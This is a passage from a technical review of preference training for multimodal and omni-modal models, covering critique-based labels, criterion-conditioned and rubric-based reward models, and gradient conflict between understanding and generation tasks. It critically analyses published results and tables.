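The PPO results partly address this. In PPO the policy always learns from its own responses, with or without critiques, and critiques still added about four points on image questions. However, the reward model in ordinary PPO was trained on other models' responses and may have judged the policy's answers less accurately. A better control would be to sample two answers from the policy, have a judge trained on binary labels choose between them, and use those pairs for DPO. If critique pairs still gave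 better results, the gain could be attributed to the written critiques.

Critiques may also reduce the amount of labelling needed. Ji and colleagues trained critics on 25%, 50% and 75% of the critiques, had each one produce the same number of pairs, and found that even a small share beat ordinary DPO. They conclude that a few critiques are more useful than many binary labels. That is probably true per record, but it doesn't account for annotation time. If a critique takes four times as long to write as a binary label, a quarter of the critiques takes as long as all the labels. Critiques look most worthwhile for video, where annotators spend most of their time watching whichever format they use.

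### One format, but separate models

The experiments don't test the claim that language connects the modalities, because no critic had to apply what it had learned about images to audio. Each critic started as a copy of the model it would criticise. The audio model learned from critiques of answers about audio, and the image models from critiques of answers about images. The modalities shared only a record format, an advantage that binary labels also offer.

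The tests also leave out generated audio and video. Ji and colleagues note that the method requires models that understand language. For the barking dog, the critic would have to detect that the door slams too early and the generator would have to follow the advice, and one model may not have both abilities. A sound generator trained on short descriptions might ignore "remove the hiss", or even add a hiss because the word appears in the prompt. A model that both understands and generates audio might manage it, but this has not yet been shown.

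### A criterion in front of the comparison

Jin and colleagues leave the label as it is and add an instruction about what to judge. Their reward model receives a criterion c together with the prompt x and a response y, and the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

P(A preferred to B under c) = sigmoid(r(c, x, A) − r(c, x, B))

Written criteria can make conflicting labels consistent when annotators judge different things. Suppose twenty people compare the two clips of the dog and the door. Ten care about the order of the sounds and choose clip A, and ten care about the hiss and choose clip B. Without criteria, the loss is lowest when the two clips have equal scores, so the reward model learns that neither is better. With criteria, the model can score A two points higher under "judge the order of the sounds" and B two points higher under "judge how clean the recording is".

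The training data contain about 248,000 general pairs without a criterion and 69,000 pairs with one, but no audio. The general pairs come from existing datasets: 50,000 for text, 133,000 for questions about images, 53,000 for generated images and 12,000 for generated video.

Jin and colleagues generated nearly all of the 69,000 criteria with GPT-4o. They gave it existing pairs of responses and had it write a preference that would favour one of the two, along with the matching label. GPT-4o-mini and two open models then checked that the label followed from the criterion. This produced 24,000 pairs for text, 28,000 for questions about images and 17,000 for generated images, but none for video or audio. The procedure is cheap, and it can create criteria that favour the response that would usually lose. But a musician might judge a recording by very different criteria from the ones GPT-4o generates.

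### Testing judges on stated criteria

Three doctoral students who co-wrote the paper also wrote the criteria for the benchmark, which has 3,725 records in nine tasks. After writing a criterion for each pair, they labelled the pair independently. They discarded 23% of the records because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and another 15% because they couldn't agree on a label. They report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.701, which is interpreted like kappa.

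That agreement is high for labels that include sound and video, and it supports the idea that people agree more once they know what to judge. But three colleagues who wrote the instructions should agree more than strangers. A criterion also removes the hardest part of the decision, deciding how much each quality should count.

The benchmark may also contain fewer distinct responses than its size suggests. Jin and colleagues report an average of 7.6 criteria per pair for generated images. If each of the 509 image records holds one criterion, the records come from fewer than 70 pairs of images. For generated audio, the same arithmetic gives about 137 pairs of clips, all from one generator, Tango.

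General-purpose models often have trouble applying a criterion that conflicts with their own preferences. Jin and colleagues first had models choose without a criterion, then compared their accuracy on records where the criterion agreed with that choice and records where it didn't. It was lower where the two disagreed, by 26.32% for GPT-4o-mini and 18.50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In one published example, the request was to replace the coffee in a picture with beer. The criterion was whether the edited spot clearly showed a cup of beer, recognisable by its foam and colour, and the annotators chose picture B. GPT-4o described the drinks in B as recognisable beer but chose A because B contained several glasses and had also changed a cupcake. Those are fair complaints about the picture as a whole, but the criterion didn't cover them. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may follow criteria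 better.

### What happened without the criterion-labelled pairs

Jin and colleagues trained the same model on the general pairs alone to test whether the 69,000 pairs mattered. The table shows accuracy in percent on the version of the benchmark that includes ties.

| Task | All training data | General pairs only | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 75.30 | 54.92 | −20.4 |
| Questions about images | 60.23 | 49.80 | −10.4 |
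| Questions about video | 68.85 | 64.79 | −4.1 |
| Questions about audio | 70.59 | 55.74 | −14.9 |
| Image generation | 58.35 | 59.14 | +0.8 |
| Video generation | 64.08 | 61.06 | −3.0 |
| Audio generation | 63.99 | 64.00 | 0.0 |
| 3D generation | 67.88 | 64.90 | −3.0 |
| Image editing | 58.95 | 53.71 | −5.2 |
| Average | 65.36 | 58.67 | −6.7 |

Accuracy fell by an average of 12.4 points on the four tasks with text responses, but by only 2.1 points on the five tasks where the responses are pictures, videos, sounds or 3D objects.

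Removing these pairs also removed 22% of the training data, so the model lost examples as well as criteria. The lost examples probably explain little of the drop on text, since 50,000 general text pairs remained. A cleaner test would keep all 69,000 pairs, delete only the criteria, and relabel by overall preference any pairs whose labels the criteria had reversed.

On text records without ties, MiniCPM-o-2.6, the model Jin and colleagues started from, chose correctly 74.0% of the time. Training it on general pairs reduced this to 62.3%, and training it on all the data raised it to 85.8%. The original model gave its verdict in words while the trained ones gave scores, so the three figures aren't perfectly comparable. Still, they suggest that a reward model trained only on overall preferences learns one fixed standard and then has trouble applying any other.

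The result for questions about audio is the best evidence that written criteria can help a model apply what it learned in one modality to another. The training data contain no audio, yet adding criterion-labelled pairs for text and images raised accuracy on these questions by nearly 15 points. The model evidently learned to follow criteria in general. But it was judging written answers, and that skill may not extend to judging sound itself, since the criterion-labelled pairs made no difference for generated audio.

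They didn't help with generated images either, even though 17,000 of them covered such images. Perhaps the better picture usually wins on most criteria, so a model that doesn't use the criterion does nearly as well. The text records may contain more reversals, since their prompts came partly from RPR, another dataset with written criteria. The model may also interpret the criterion correctly but fail to detect the relevant detail in the picture. Comparing accuracy on reversed and unreversed picture records would help separate these explanations.

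These results measure how well a reward model follows criteria, and the benchmark always supplies a criterion. The ablation therefore can't show whether training on criterion-labelled data makes a reward model better at predicting what people prefer overall. This matters for aligning a policy because most users never state a criterion. Someone who types "a dog barks twice, then a door slams" wants a good clip but doesn't say how to judge it. A developer using this kind of reward model has to supply the missing criteria, and the obvious choice is to use the same list for every prompt.

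### Five headings for every answer

Such a list is a rubric, and Kong and colleagues built a training set around one without any human labels:

1. A stronger and a weaker model answer the same question about an image, a video or a sound. For many pairs these are the 7-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of one model.
2. Two "teacher" models, GPT-4o-mini and Doubao-1.5-Pro, judge both answers. Each teacher gives each answer an overall score from 0 to 10, names a winner, and writes reasons under five headings: fluency, relevance, accuracy, reasoning and safety.
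3. If the teachers name the same winner, the system averages their scores and keeps one set of reasons or merges the two. If they disagree, or if either one declares a tie, it discards the pair.
4. Fixed rules then remove duplicates, empty answers, contradictory records and pairs in which both answers are poor.

About 41,000 pairs remained: 17,000 for images, 12,200 for video and 11,800 for audio. The teachers write an explanation under each of the five headings but give only one overall score, so nobody can later change how much accuracy counts against fluency.

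Using teachers to label the pairs was better than assuming that the stronger model always gives the better answer. When Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and its 3-billion-parameter version answered questions about audio, GPT-4o-mini preferred the smaller model's answer in 32% of pairs, so labelling every answer from the larger model as better would have produced many wrong labels.

The discards also suggest that the teachers had the most trouble with audio. In pairs from 7- and 3-billion-parameter versions of the same model, the system discarded 17% for images, 19% for video and 29% for audio. The audio pairs came from a different model family, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the low agreement among people about sound. As with the human datasets that kept only agreed pairs, the filter removes genuine differences of opinion along with mistakes.

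Four people checked the surviving labels on 300 pairs. Their majority choice matched the dataset's label 83% of the time (82% for images and video, 85% for audio), which is quite good for a dataset that nobody labelled by hand. The audio figure is surprisingly high, but it covers only 100 pairs, and the filter had already removed the audio pairs on which the teachers disagreed. The reviewers found 79% of the written reasons coherent, accurate to the input and consistent with the verdict.

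### What the judge has to write

Omni-RRM, the reward model trained on these pairs, comes in versions with 3 and 7 billion parameters. It first learns to imitate the teachers' records. GRPO then trains it further with a reward that has three parts:

reward = 0.5 × preference + 0.3 × rubric + 0.2 × format

The preference part is higher when the model names the right winner and gives scores close to the teachers'. The format part depends on whether the record is valid. The rubric part depends mostly on whether each of the five headings has some text under it, and otherwise on whether words such as "better" and "than" point to the same winner as the verdict.

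This reward doesn't depend on whether the reasons are true. The model earns as much for writing "A is more accurate than B" as for saying exactly which fact B got wrong. Its reasons are probably not empty, because it learned from the teachers to write plausible ones and has to name the right winner. But the 79% that people accepted were the teachers' reasons, and Omni-RRM's own may not be as good.

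To measure the effect of the reasons, Kong and colleagues trained a second version without reasons, using the same two stages. The table shows how often each version picked the better response, in percent.

| Test | 3B, no reasons | 3B, with reasons | 7B, no reasons | 7B, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench (images) | 56.9 | 58.5 | 64.0 | 67.1 |
| Multimodal RewardBench (images) | 54.7 | 68.9 | 60.6 | 72.9 |
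| ShareGPT-Video | 60.0 | 67.4 | 68.7 | 80.2 |
| Audio-HH-RLHF | 63.8 | 65.1 | 64.3 | 66.8 |
| Average | 58.9 | 65.0 | 64.4 | 71.8 |

The version with reasons scored higher on every test at both model sizes, by more than seven points on average for the larger model. Most of the gain came from two of the four tests. On audio, the gain was 1.3 points for the small model and 2.5 for the large one.

Kong and colleagues describe the critique as coming before the judgement, but the output format in their appendix puts both scores and the winner before the reasons. A language model generates text in order, so a judge that follows this format names the winner before it writes any reasons, and those reasons can't affect its choice. The improvement in its decisions would then have to come from training, where learning to explain the teachers' choices may have taught the model what to look for.

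Jin and colleagues tested the other order by having general-purpose models write a critique before their verdict. This helped weaker models but did little for stronger ones, and sometimes made them slightly worse. A rubric might therefore matter less as judges improve.

### Is it the rubric or just the writing?

The version without reasons has no written feedback, so the experiment can't show whether the five fixed headings matter. A judge trained on free-form critiques of the same pairs might have done just as well. In a related comparison, Kong and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on image pairs from their own data and, separately, on an equal amount of data from LLaVA-Critic, whose feedback has no fixed structure. After both stages of training, accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 68.0% with their data and 58.8% with LLaVA-Critic's.

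However, half of the LLaVA-Critic examples rated a single response instead of comparing two, and the test consists of comparisons. The GRPO rewards also differed between the two datasets. After the imitation stage alone, the scores were only 2.2 percentage points apart (60.5% and 58.3%). The rubric may well have contributed, but this comparison changes too many things at once to show how much.

The evidence better supports having the judge compare responses than having it grade each one alone. Jin and colleagues had six general-purpose models judge the same records both ways. Accuracy was 18 to 29 points lower when the models scored one response at a time, probably in part because two responses often get the same whole-number score. Kong and colleagues likewise describe Omni-RRM as a model for comparisons and don't treat its scores as absolute. A rubric therefore doesn't make a picture's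 score comparable with a recording's.

### An audio test without sounds to judge

The audio row in the table tests only whether a judge can understand a clearly spoken question and choose the better answer. It uses Audio-HH-RLHF, which Kong and colleagues made from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between text answers to text prompts. They converted the prompts to speech with a synthesizer and kept the original labels. The judge never has to notice a hiss, a wrong note or the order of two noises. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic speech lacks the noise and variety of real recordings, and report that they found no suitable benchmark for real audio.

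They also tested the models on the ordinary text version of HH-RLHF, which lets us estimate how much of the improvement has to do with sound.

| Prompt | Before training (%) | Omni-RRM-7B (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 67.6 | 69.8 | 2.2 |
| Spoken | 62.4 | 66.8 | 4.4 |

If the two tests use similar pairs, about half of the gain on spoken prompts also appears without any audio. The other half may reflect better speech understanding, which is useful for a voice assistant but provides little evidence about judging audio.

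The video result needs similar caution. Kong and colleagues describe the ShareGPT-Video labels as human ratings, but the title of the paper they cite for the dataset, *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward*, suggests that a language model supplied them. If so, the 80.2% measures how well a judge trained on two AI models' preferences agrees with another AI model. Kong and colleagues also kept only pairs with a large difference in rating, which are easier to judge.

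### Where a shared rubric runs out

All 41,000 training pairs consist of written answers, so one list of five headings could cover questions about images, video and audio. Fluency and reasoning are sensible criteria for an answer about a recording, but they mean very little for a recording itself, such as the one of the dog and the door. A rubric for generated sound or video would also need headings specific to the modality, like those that Ji and colleagues gave the annotators of align-anything-200k.

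Even a good list of headings doesn't specify how much each one should count. The teachers' instructions for Omni-RRM base the score on how many headings an answer falls short on and how badly. An answer with minor issues under one or two headings gets 6 to 8 points, one that is deficient under two or three gets 3 to 5, and one that is poor under four or five gets 0 to 2. The answer "Jacob Zuma" to the question about the South African president is fluent, relevant and safe, but wrong. None of the bands describes an answer with a single serious fault, so the instructions leave it up to each teacher how many points to deduct for the error.

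## Do preferences from different modalities conflict in training?

A rubric can use different headings for written answers and sound clips, but an omni-modal model still has to learn from both with one set of parameters. Researchers often worry that preferences from different modalities will conflict, and they use the word in three senses:

1. Modalities can reward different qualities. A repeated phrase usually makes a written answer worse, while a repeated chorus often makes a song better.
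2. Training on one modality or task can lower performance on another. This is negative transfer.
3. Two training objectives can push the same parameters in opposite directions. This is gradient conflict.

Different tastes across modalities can cause opposing gradients, and opposing gradients can make the model worse, but different tastes don't always cause opposing gradients. All three kinds of conflict occur in a very small reward model with a single weight, w, on the amount of repetition. Suppose the preferred answer in each text pair has one repetition fewer, and the preferred song in each music pair has one more. When w is 0, the Bradley–Terry loss pushes w down by 0.5 for each text pair and up by 0.5 for each music pair. With equal numbers of pairs, the pushes cancel, so w stays at 0 and the model can only guess on both.

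If the model instead has one weight for repetition in text and another for repetition in music, text pairs change only the first weight and music pairs only the second, so the model learns both preferences. The preferences differ as much as before, but they no longer cause negative transfer or gradient conflict.

A large network can behave like the second model because its input shows whether it is judging text or music, so the modality acts as a criterion supplied with every response. Whether a real network keeps the two preferences separate depends on its size, design and data, so only experiments can show whether it does.

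Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Unification*, propose a test for negative transfer. Developers start from one model, train a separate copy on each capability j, and measure every capability i before and after:

C_ij = score on i after training on j − score on i before

The entries with i = j are the intended gains, and the others are side effects. Training passes if the intended gain is reliably above zero and no side effect could plausibly be worse than a limit chosen in advance.

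Luo and colleagues also report side effects from ordinary fine-tuning, without preference data. Fine-tuning raised the score of Bagel, a model that understands and generates images, from 0.519 to 0.526 on MMMU but lowered it from 65.9 to 61.2 on MM-Vet. Both tests consist of questions about images, so a loss can occur even within one kind of task. Fine-tuning also cut the score of TokenFlow, another such model, from 71.29 to 22.16 on an image-generation test. Luo and colleagues caution that these results don't show that sharing parameters caused the losses.

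### Reward models trained on different tasks

Jin and colleagues tested this more directly with preference data for their omni-modal reward model. They trained the same starting model separately on text pairs (about 74,000), questions about images (161,000), generated images and video (82,000), and all of these together (317,000). The table shows percent accuracy on the version of their benchmark without ties, where guessing gives 50%.

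| Task judged | Text only | Image questions only | Generated images and video | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 85.25 | 85.79 | 59.84 | 85.79 |
| Questions about images | 67.20 | 73.72 | 55.35 | 72.79 |
| Questions about video | 76.84 | 77.89 | 59.74 | 79.47 |
| Questions about audio | 74.55 | 74.25 | 63.47 | 75.45 |
| Image generation | 51.47 | 47.62 | 67.80 | 67.12 |
| Video generation | 49.79 | 54.94 | 73.61 | 72.75 |
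| Audio generation | 58.08 | 63.64 | 58.84 | 66.41 |
| 3D generation | 56.06 | 57.95 | 77.27 | 77.65 |
| Image editing | 59.90 | 61.35 | 65.70 | 65.70 |

The model trained on generated images and video is 26 points worse on text than the model trained on everything. On the version with ties, it scores 52.28%, compared with 75.30% for the model trained on everything. It had no text pairs to learn from, so it may never have learned to judge text, rather than having suffered severe negative transfer. Jin and colleagues can't easily show how much ability it lost, because the untrained model gave verdicts in words while the trained ones gave scores.

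A fairer test of conflict is whether adding the other tasks made the model worse at a task it had already trained on. For generated images, accuracy with ties was 58.93% after training on generation data and 58.35% after training on everything, a difference of three records out of 509. For generated video, the figures were 64.84% and 64.08%, a difference of four records out of 529. On questions about images, the model trained on everything scored 0.9 points lower than the specialised model when ties were excluded and 0.6 points higher when they were included.

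Jin and colleagues report one score for each model and task, without repeated runs or confidence intervals. If two equally good models differed on one image record in ten, with one right and the other wrong, the gap between their scores would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, more than twice the observed gap. The results are therefore consistent with either no conflict or a loss of a point or two.

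Joint training also had some benefits. The model trained on everything did best on generated audio and on questions about video and audio, none of which appeared in its training data. But it led the best specialised model by less than three points, and it had about two to four times as many training pairs.

The kind of response mattered more than the modality of the prompt. A model trained only on text pairs scored 76.84% on questions about video, where the responses are written answers, but was at chance on generated images and video. Generated audio fits this pattern less well, because training on questions about images worked better for it than training on generated images and video.

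Jin and colleagues found a similar division when they compared the scores of many existing models. Scores on text, image and video understanding correlated with one another at 0.8 to 0.9, and scores on image, video and 3D generation mostly correlated at 0.7 to 0.8. But these correlations are weaker evidence than the training experiment, because a larger or newer model tends to be better at everything, which would produce high correlations even if learning one task didn't help with another.

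### Leaving out one modality

Kong and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter version of their rubric-based judge on different combinations of images, video and audio. The table shows its accuracy in percent, with the untrained model in the first row.

| Training data | Training pairs | Images | Video | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 53.7 | 58.1 | 58.7 |
| Audio | 11,800 | 52.4 | 65.8 | 63.8 |
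| Video and audio | 24,000 | 53.0 | 66.7 | 64.0 |
| Images and audio | 28,800 | 55.7 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| All three | 41,000 | 58.5 | 67.4 | 65.1 |

The version trained on all three modalities did best on every test. Kong and colleagues conclude that modalities share preference signals, such as whether an answer is accurate or complete, and that audio benefits from the larger collections of image and video pairs.

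The audio result supports this only weakly. Accuracy rose from 63.8% with audio alone to 65.1% with all modalities, but adding only images lowered it slightly and adding only video raised it by just 0.2 points. The paper gives a single accuracy for each combination. Even on a test of 1,000 pairs, each score would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the audio pattern could be due to chance.

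The drop in image accuracy from 58.5% to 53.0% without image data is more convincing. It shows that the judge needed image pairs to improve on images. Video accuracy depended much less on video pairs. Training on audio alone raised it by 7.7 points, most of the 9.3-point gain from all the data, while adding video pairs to images and audio contributed only 0.4 points. Most of the improvement on video therefore probably came from learning how to compare answers and commit to a verdict.

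Leaving out a modality also shrinks the dataset. Leaving out images removes 41% of the pairs, and leaving out video removes 30%. Kong and colleagues could have replaced the missing pairs with extra ones from the remaining modalities to test whether variety helps or just quantity. The responses were also all written answers, so the judge's training never combined preferences about prose with preferences about sound.

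These results and UnifiedReward's gains from joint training give little sign that mixing preferences from different modalities harms a shared reward model. The main risk is leaving a type of response out of the training data.

### Preference training for a model that answers and draws

A policy has a harder job than a reward model because it has to generate the text or image itself, often with the same parameters for both. Rao and Rachuri (2026), in *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, tested whether image understanding and image generation conflict when a model is trained on both with DPO. They used the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro, an open model that answers questions about images and generates images from text. Janus-Pro has separate image encoders for the two tasks but uses the same language model for both. It generates an image as a sequence of 576 tokens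 from a vocabulary of 16,384.

No human chose between the responses in their data. For image understanding, Janus-Pro answered each question twice, and a program selected the answer that mentioned more facts from human captions of the image, yielding 1,300 pairs. For image generation, the preferred image was a real photograph and the rejected one was generated by Janus-Pro from the photograph's caption. An automatic measure removed pairs in which the photograph didn't match the caption better than the generated image did, leaving 288.

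Rao and Rachuri trained small sets of added parameters, called LoRA adapters, while keeping most of the original model fixed. The table shows the average change from the untrained model over three runs. The understanding score runs from 0 to 6 and depends on the number of correct facts in an answer. CLIPScore measures how well a generated image matches its prompt.

| Training method | 7B understanding | 7B CLIPScore | 1B understanding | 1B CLIPScore |
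|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding pairs only | +0.26 | −0.05 | +0.38 | −0.25 |
| Generation pairs only | +0.01 | −0.13 | −0.01 | −0.97 |
| Both, equal weights | −0.01 | +0.06 | +0.15 | −0.46 |
| Both, opposing parts removed (PCGrad) | +0.02 | −0.15 | +0.13 | −0.48 |
| Both, weights from gradient sizes | +0.01 | +0.15 | +0.18 | −0.71 |
| Both, weights from sequence lengths | +0.04 | −0.18 | +0.17 | −0.69 |
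| Both, fixed weights | +0.03 | −0.13 | +0.16 | −0.65 |

In the larger model, understanding pairs improved the answers without noticeably changing the pictures. Rao and Rachuri attribute 42% of the improvement to longer answers, which had room for more facts. Generation pairs didn't change the answers or improve the pictures. Neither kind of training measurably harmed the other capability, so the matrix that Luo and colleagues propose would show no significant side effects. But training on both kinds of pairs at once erased the gain in understanding. The matrix wouldn't show this loss, because it covers only one kind of training at a time.

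No method reliably improved image generation. In the smaller model, every method lowered CLIPScore, and training on generation pairs alone lowered it by 0.97, about three standard errors.

Conflict between tasks can't explain this failure, since it also happened without any understanding data. The DPO loss starts at log 2, or 0.693, because the policy and the reference policy are identical at first. After training on generation pairs, the loss was still 0.691, so the larger model had learned almost nothing about which image to prefer.

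Rao and Rachuri suspect that the problem lies in how Janus-Pro represents images. They argue that the quality of a picture depends on how all 576 tokens fit together, while DPO adds up the log-probabilities of individual tokens. But Chameleon also generates images from discrete tokens, and its scores on two measures of image quality rose when Ji and colleagues trained it with DPO on align-anything-200k. Their dataset was much larger than Rao and Rachuri's and contained judgements of the images themselves. Rao and Rachuri doubt that more pairs would help, but they tested only between about 150 and 288 pairs.

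### Opposing gradients and unequal ones

Rao and Rachuri looked for gradient conflict by calculating a separate gradient for each of 200 pairs from each task. A gradient is the list of changes to the parameters that would alter the loss fastest. The cosine between two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

For the larger model, the average cosine between the tasks was −0.0001. This looks like clear evidence against conflict, but a gradient from a single pair is mostly noise. Two pairs from the same task had an average cosine of only 0.040 for understanding and 0.006 for generation. If the noise in different pairs is independent,

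measured cosine ≈ true cosine × √(0.040 × 0.006) ≈ 0.015 × true cosine

Even if the two tasks were directly opposed, the measured average would be only about −0.015. The observed average is −0.0001, with a standard error of about 0.0002, so the true cosine is within a few hundredths of zero. Rao and Rachuri's conclusion therefore holds for the larger model, although the evidence is weaker than it looks from the measured value alone.

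The smaller model's cosines averaged −0.003, and four-fifths of them were negative. If its gradients were equally noisy, the true cosine would be about −0.2, a mild but real conflict. This estimate is rough because the within-task figures may differ in the smaller model.

Generation gradients were about 14 times as large as understanding gradients in the 7B model and 11 times as large in the 1B model. Rao and Rachuri attribute most of the difference to sequence length, since DPO adds up 576 terms for an image and only about 30 to 100 for an answer. By the same reasoning, the imbalance could be larger in a model that represents long recordings or videos as even more tokens.

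The optimizer may explain why a large generation gradient would prevent learning from a small understanding gradient, even though the two are at right angles and don't cancel. Rao and Rachuri used AdamW, which divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. They also shrank any gradient above a fixed size. A large generation gradient makes both adjustments stronger, which shrinks the understanding part of the step.

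The remedy for this imbalance is to give understanding more weight. In one version, the weights were set from gradients measured during training and settled at about 0.93 for understanding and 0.07 for generation. Calculating them from the sequence lengths instead gave almost the same weights. Rao and Rachuri call the imbalance the dominant cause of interference, but correcting it restored at most 0.05 of the 0.27 points that the larger model had lost in joint training, and none of the gains was statistically significant. If the imbalance were the main cause, correcting it should have recovered more of the loss.

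In this experiment, negative transfer occurred with almost no gradient conflict. PCGrad, which removes the opposing parts of two gradients, had almost nothing to remove in the larger model and didn't restore the lost gain.

### Does less gradient conflict give a better model?

In *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption behind methods such as PCGrad, using an artificial world of five-by-five grids with coloured objects. In the generation task, a model reads a description and fills in the 25 cells. In the understanding task, it answers a question about a grid, such as the colour of a cell. The model has only 3.2 million parameters, and the two tasks share all of them.

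This small scale made it practical to train 63 versions, one for each combination of seven gradient-combining methods, three data mixtures and three random seeds. Jiang and colleagues measured gradient conflict a quarter of the way through training and checked whether it predicted the average of the two final accuracies.

The average amount of opposition was not reliably correlated with the final result (rank correlation −0.20, 95% interval −0.46 to 0.08). One of the model's six blocks showed a stronger correlation, −0.36, but with so many measures, one such result could be due to chance. The experiment could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.36 or more in magnitude, so a weaker relationship is still possible.

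Some correlations were stronger when Jiang and colleagues measured conflict and accuracy at the same point in training. The correlation with accuracy was −0.32 for the cosine and +0.34 for the share of parameter groups with opposing gradients. A low cosine and a high share both mean more conflict, so both results associate more conflict with slightly better models, although the paper describes the signs as inconsistent. The association did not hold among models that had mastered generation, but it gives no reason to reduce conflict.

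They also removed the conflict directly, by taking out the part of the generation gradient that lay along the understanding gradient. This changed average accuracy by 0.002, while changing the random seed changed it by 0.037. The test is not very decisive because there was very little conflict to remove. Before the intervention, the average opposition was only 0.005 on a scale where 1 means complete opposition.

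The table shows average accuracy in percent for the seven methods.

| Method | What it changes | Understanding | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | Nothing | 63.0 | 99.8 |
| PCGrad | Removes opposing parts of the gradients | 64.1 | 99.9 |
| CAGrad | Looks for a step that avoids sacrificing either task | 63.6 | 99.9 |
| GradNorm | Balances the sizes of the gradients | 63.3 | 99.6 |
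| Token normalization | Scales generation down by its number of tokens | 62.2 | 60.7 |
| MGDA | Chooses the combination with the smallest total gradient | 38.9 | 100.0 |
| SOAP | Rescales the steps with a more elaborate optimizer | 54.3 | 0.0 |

PCGrad and CAGrad improved results by about a point at most. MGDA favours the task with the smaller gradient, which was generation in this case, so understanding suffered. SOAP failed completely at generation even though its conflict measures looked normal.

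Token normalization failed in some runs because generation already had the smaller gradient. In ordinary joint training, the understanding gradient was about 40 times as large as the generation gradient by the end, even though generation had more tokens. Jiang and colleagues say their testbed reproduces the imbalance that Rao and Rachuri found, but in Janus-Pro the generation gradient was larger. Choosing weights from token counts alone could therefore make an imbalance worse, so it is safer to measure the gradients first.

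Training loss predicted average accuracy much better than gradient conflict did. Its rank correlation with accuracy was −0.42 a quarter of the way through training and −0.93 at the end. With Janus-Pro too, the clearest warning that DPO wasn't working was a generation loss stuck at log 2. These results are a reason to track loss separately for each modality in multimodal preference training, preferably on pairs that the model hasn't trained on.

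The audit can't establish what happens in a large omni-modal model, because its own model is roughly a thousandth the size of Janus-Pro, isn't pretrained, and learns from correct answers instead of preferences. Its generation task is also so easy that most methods get nearly every cell right, which leaves little room for the tasks to conflict. There is more room when generating photographs or music, which have no such limit on quality.

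### Separating layers, experts or parts of the picture

Other researchers have tried to prevent interference by having tasks share fewer parameters. Uni-X gives text and images separate parameters in the first and last layers and shares the middle ones. Symbiotic-MoE separates groups of parameters called experts. The audit tested ways of combining gradients but not designs like these.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), from the same group, report in *Beyond Layers* that removing conflict does help a larger model. They studied Show-o, which has 1.3 billion parameters and generates an image as 256 tokens, row by row. They divided the tokens into 16 groups, one for each row of the grid, and compared each group's generation gradient with the understanding gradient.

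The average cosine was −0.18 for the top quarter of the image and −0.02 for the bottom quarter, and it reached −0.42 for one row in one layer. The paper's explanation is that early tokens fix the layout and main content, which understanding also depends on, while later tokens fill in texture. Tokens whose position carried more information about an image's content did tend to conflict more.

Janus-Pro showed the same pattern at about half the strength, with a cosine of −0.11 for the top quarter. Rao and Rachuri found almost no conflict in the same 7B model, but they used DPO losses and averaged over whole images. *Beyond Layers* used ordinary training losses and batches of 64 examples, which make the gradients less noisy. Its results don't show that preference data would cause the same conflict.

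The researchers then removed the opposing part of the gradient in only the six token groups with the strongest conflict. The table shows the results for Show-o, averaged over three runs. MME consists of questions about images, and GenEval tests whether generated images match their prompts.

| Training method | MME | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 1339 | 0.550 |
| Conflict removed in random token groups | 1364 | 0.574 |
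| Separate parameters in the first and last layers | 1397 | 0.603 |
| Conflict removed in the selected token groups | 1418 | 0.627 |
| Separate layers and selected token groups | 1424 | 0.632 |
| One task only | 1431 | 0.641 |

Joint training lowered Show-o's scores by 92 points on MME and 0.091 on GenEval, compared with training on one task. If the single-task models trained for the same number of steps, they saw twice as many examples of their own task, so part of the drop may come from seeing fewer examples rather than from interference between tasks.

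Removing conflict in the selected groups recovered most of the loss. It beat separate layers by 21 points on MME (95% interval: 9 to 34) with the same number of trainable parameters. Removing conflict in random groups recovered only about 31% as much, so the choice of groups mattered. The method made fine detail in the images about 4% worse but did not measurably change overall image quality. On Janus-Pro the gain was smaller, and random groups recovered 60% of it.

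The contrast with the audit may arise because Show-o had substantial conflict in identifiable places, while the toy model had almost none to begin with. An average over a whole image can also hide the rows where the conflict occurs. Gradient conflict may therefore be worth treating in some models and irrelevant in others. A developer could check by comparing the trained model's results on each task with and without the treatment.

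A cruder remedy is to train a separate adapter for each task, which doesn't require knowing why the preferences conflict. Rao and Rachuri used one adapter for answers and another for images, and kept the whole 0.26-point gain in understanding. The system must then identify the task and load the right adapter, which is awkward when a reply mixes text and images. Separate adapters also can't learn from each other's data, which may hurt modalities with few preference pairs, such as audio.

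## How are preferences labelled when sound, picture and text must be used together?

Separate adapters don't help when one answer depends on two modalities. *Don't Let the Video Speak* (Baid, Xue and Grauman, 2026) gives the example of a video that shows a police car with its siren off. When a user asks what sounds the video contains, the model wrongly reports a siren. Researchers call this kind of error a hallucination because the answer describes something that isn't in the input. Videos of police cars often include sirens, so a model can learn to guess the sound from the picture.

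Baid and colleagues measured how much the picture interferes with a model's answers about sound. As they gave the model more frames from each video, its score on yes-or-no questions about sound fell from 76.8 to 74.0. By contrast, adding the soundtrack raised the score on questions about the picture from 61.5 to 77.2.

An ordinary preference pair may not correct this habit. For a video in which the siren is on, the preferred answer might be "a siren wails as a police car passes" and the rejected one "a police car passes". Training makes the preferred answer more probable, but the model can achieve this without using the sound, by mentioning a siren whenever the picture shows a police car. The loss would be just as low, and the model would do even worse on the silent car.

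### How OmniDPO builds its pairs

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *OmniDPO*, built preference data that should make a model use the soundtrack. They trained two policies, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o-2.6, which accept text, images, video and sound, and tested them on understanding tasks. Some of their pairs compare two answers:

1. Qwen2-Audio, a model that processes sound, describes a video's soundtrack in words.
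2. Qwen2.5-VL, a model that processes pictures but not sound, receives the video and this description and writes an answer, which becomes the preferred one.
3. Qwen2.5-VL writes another answer from the video alone, which becomes the rejected one.

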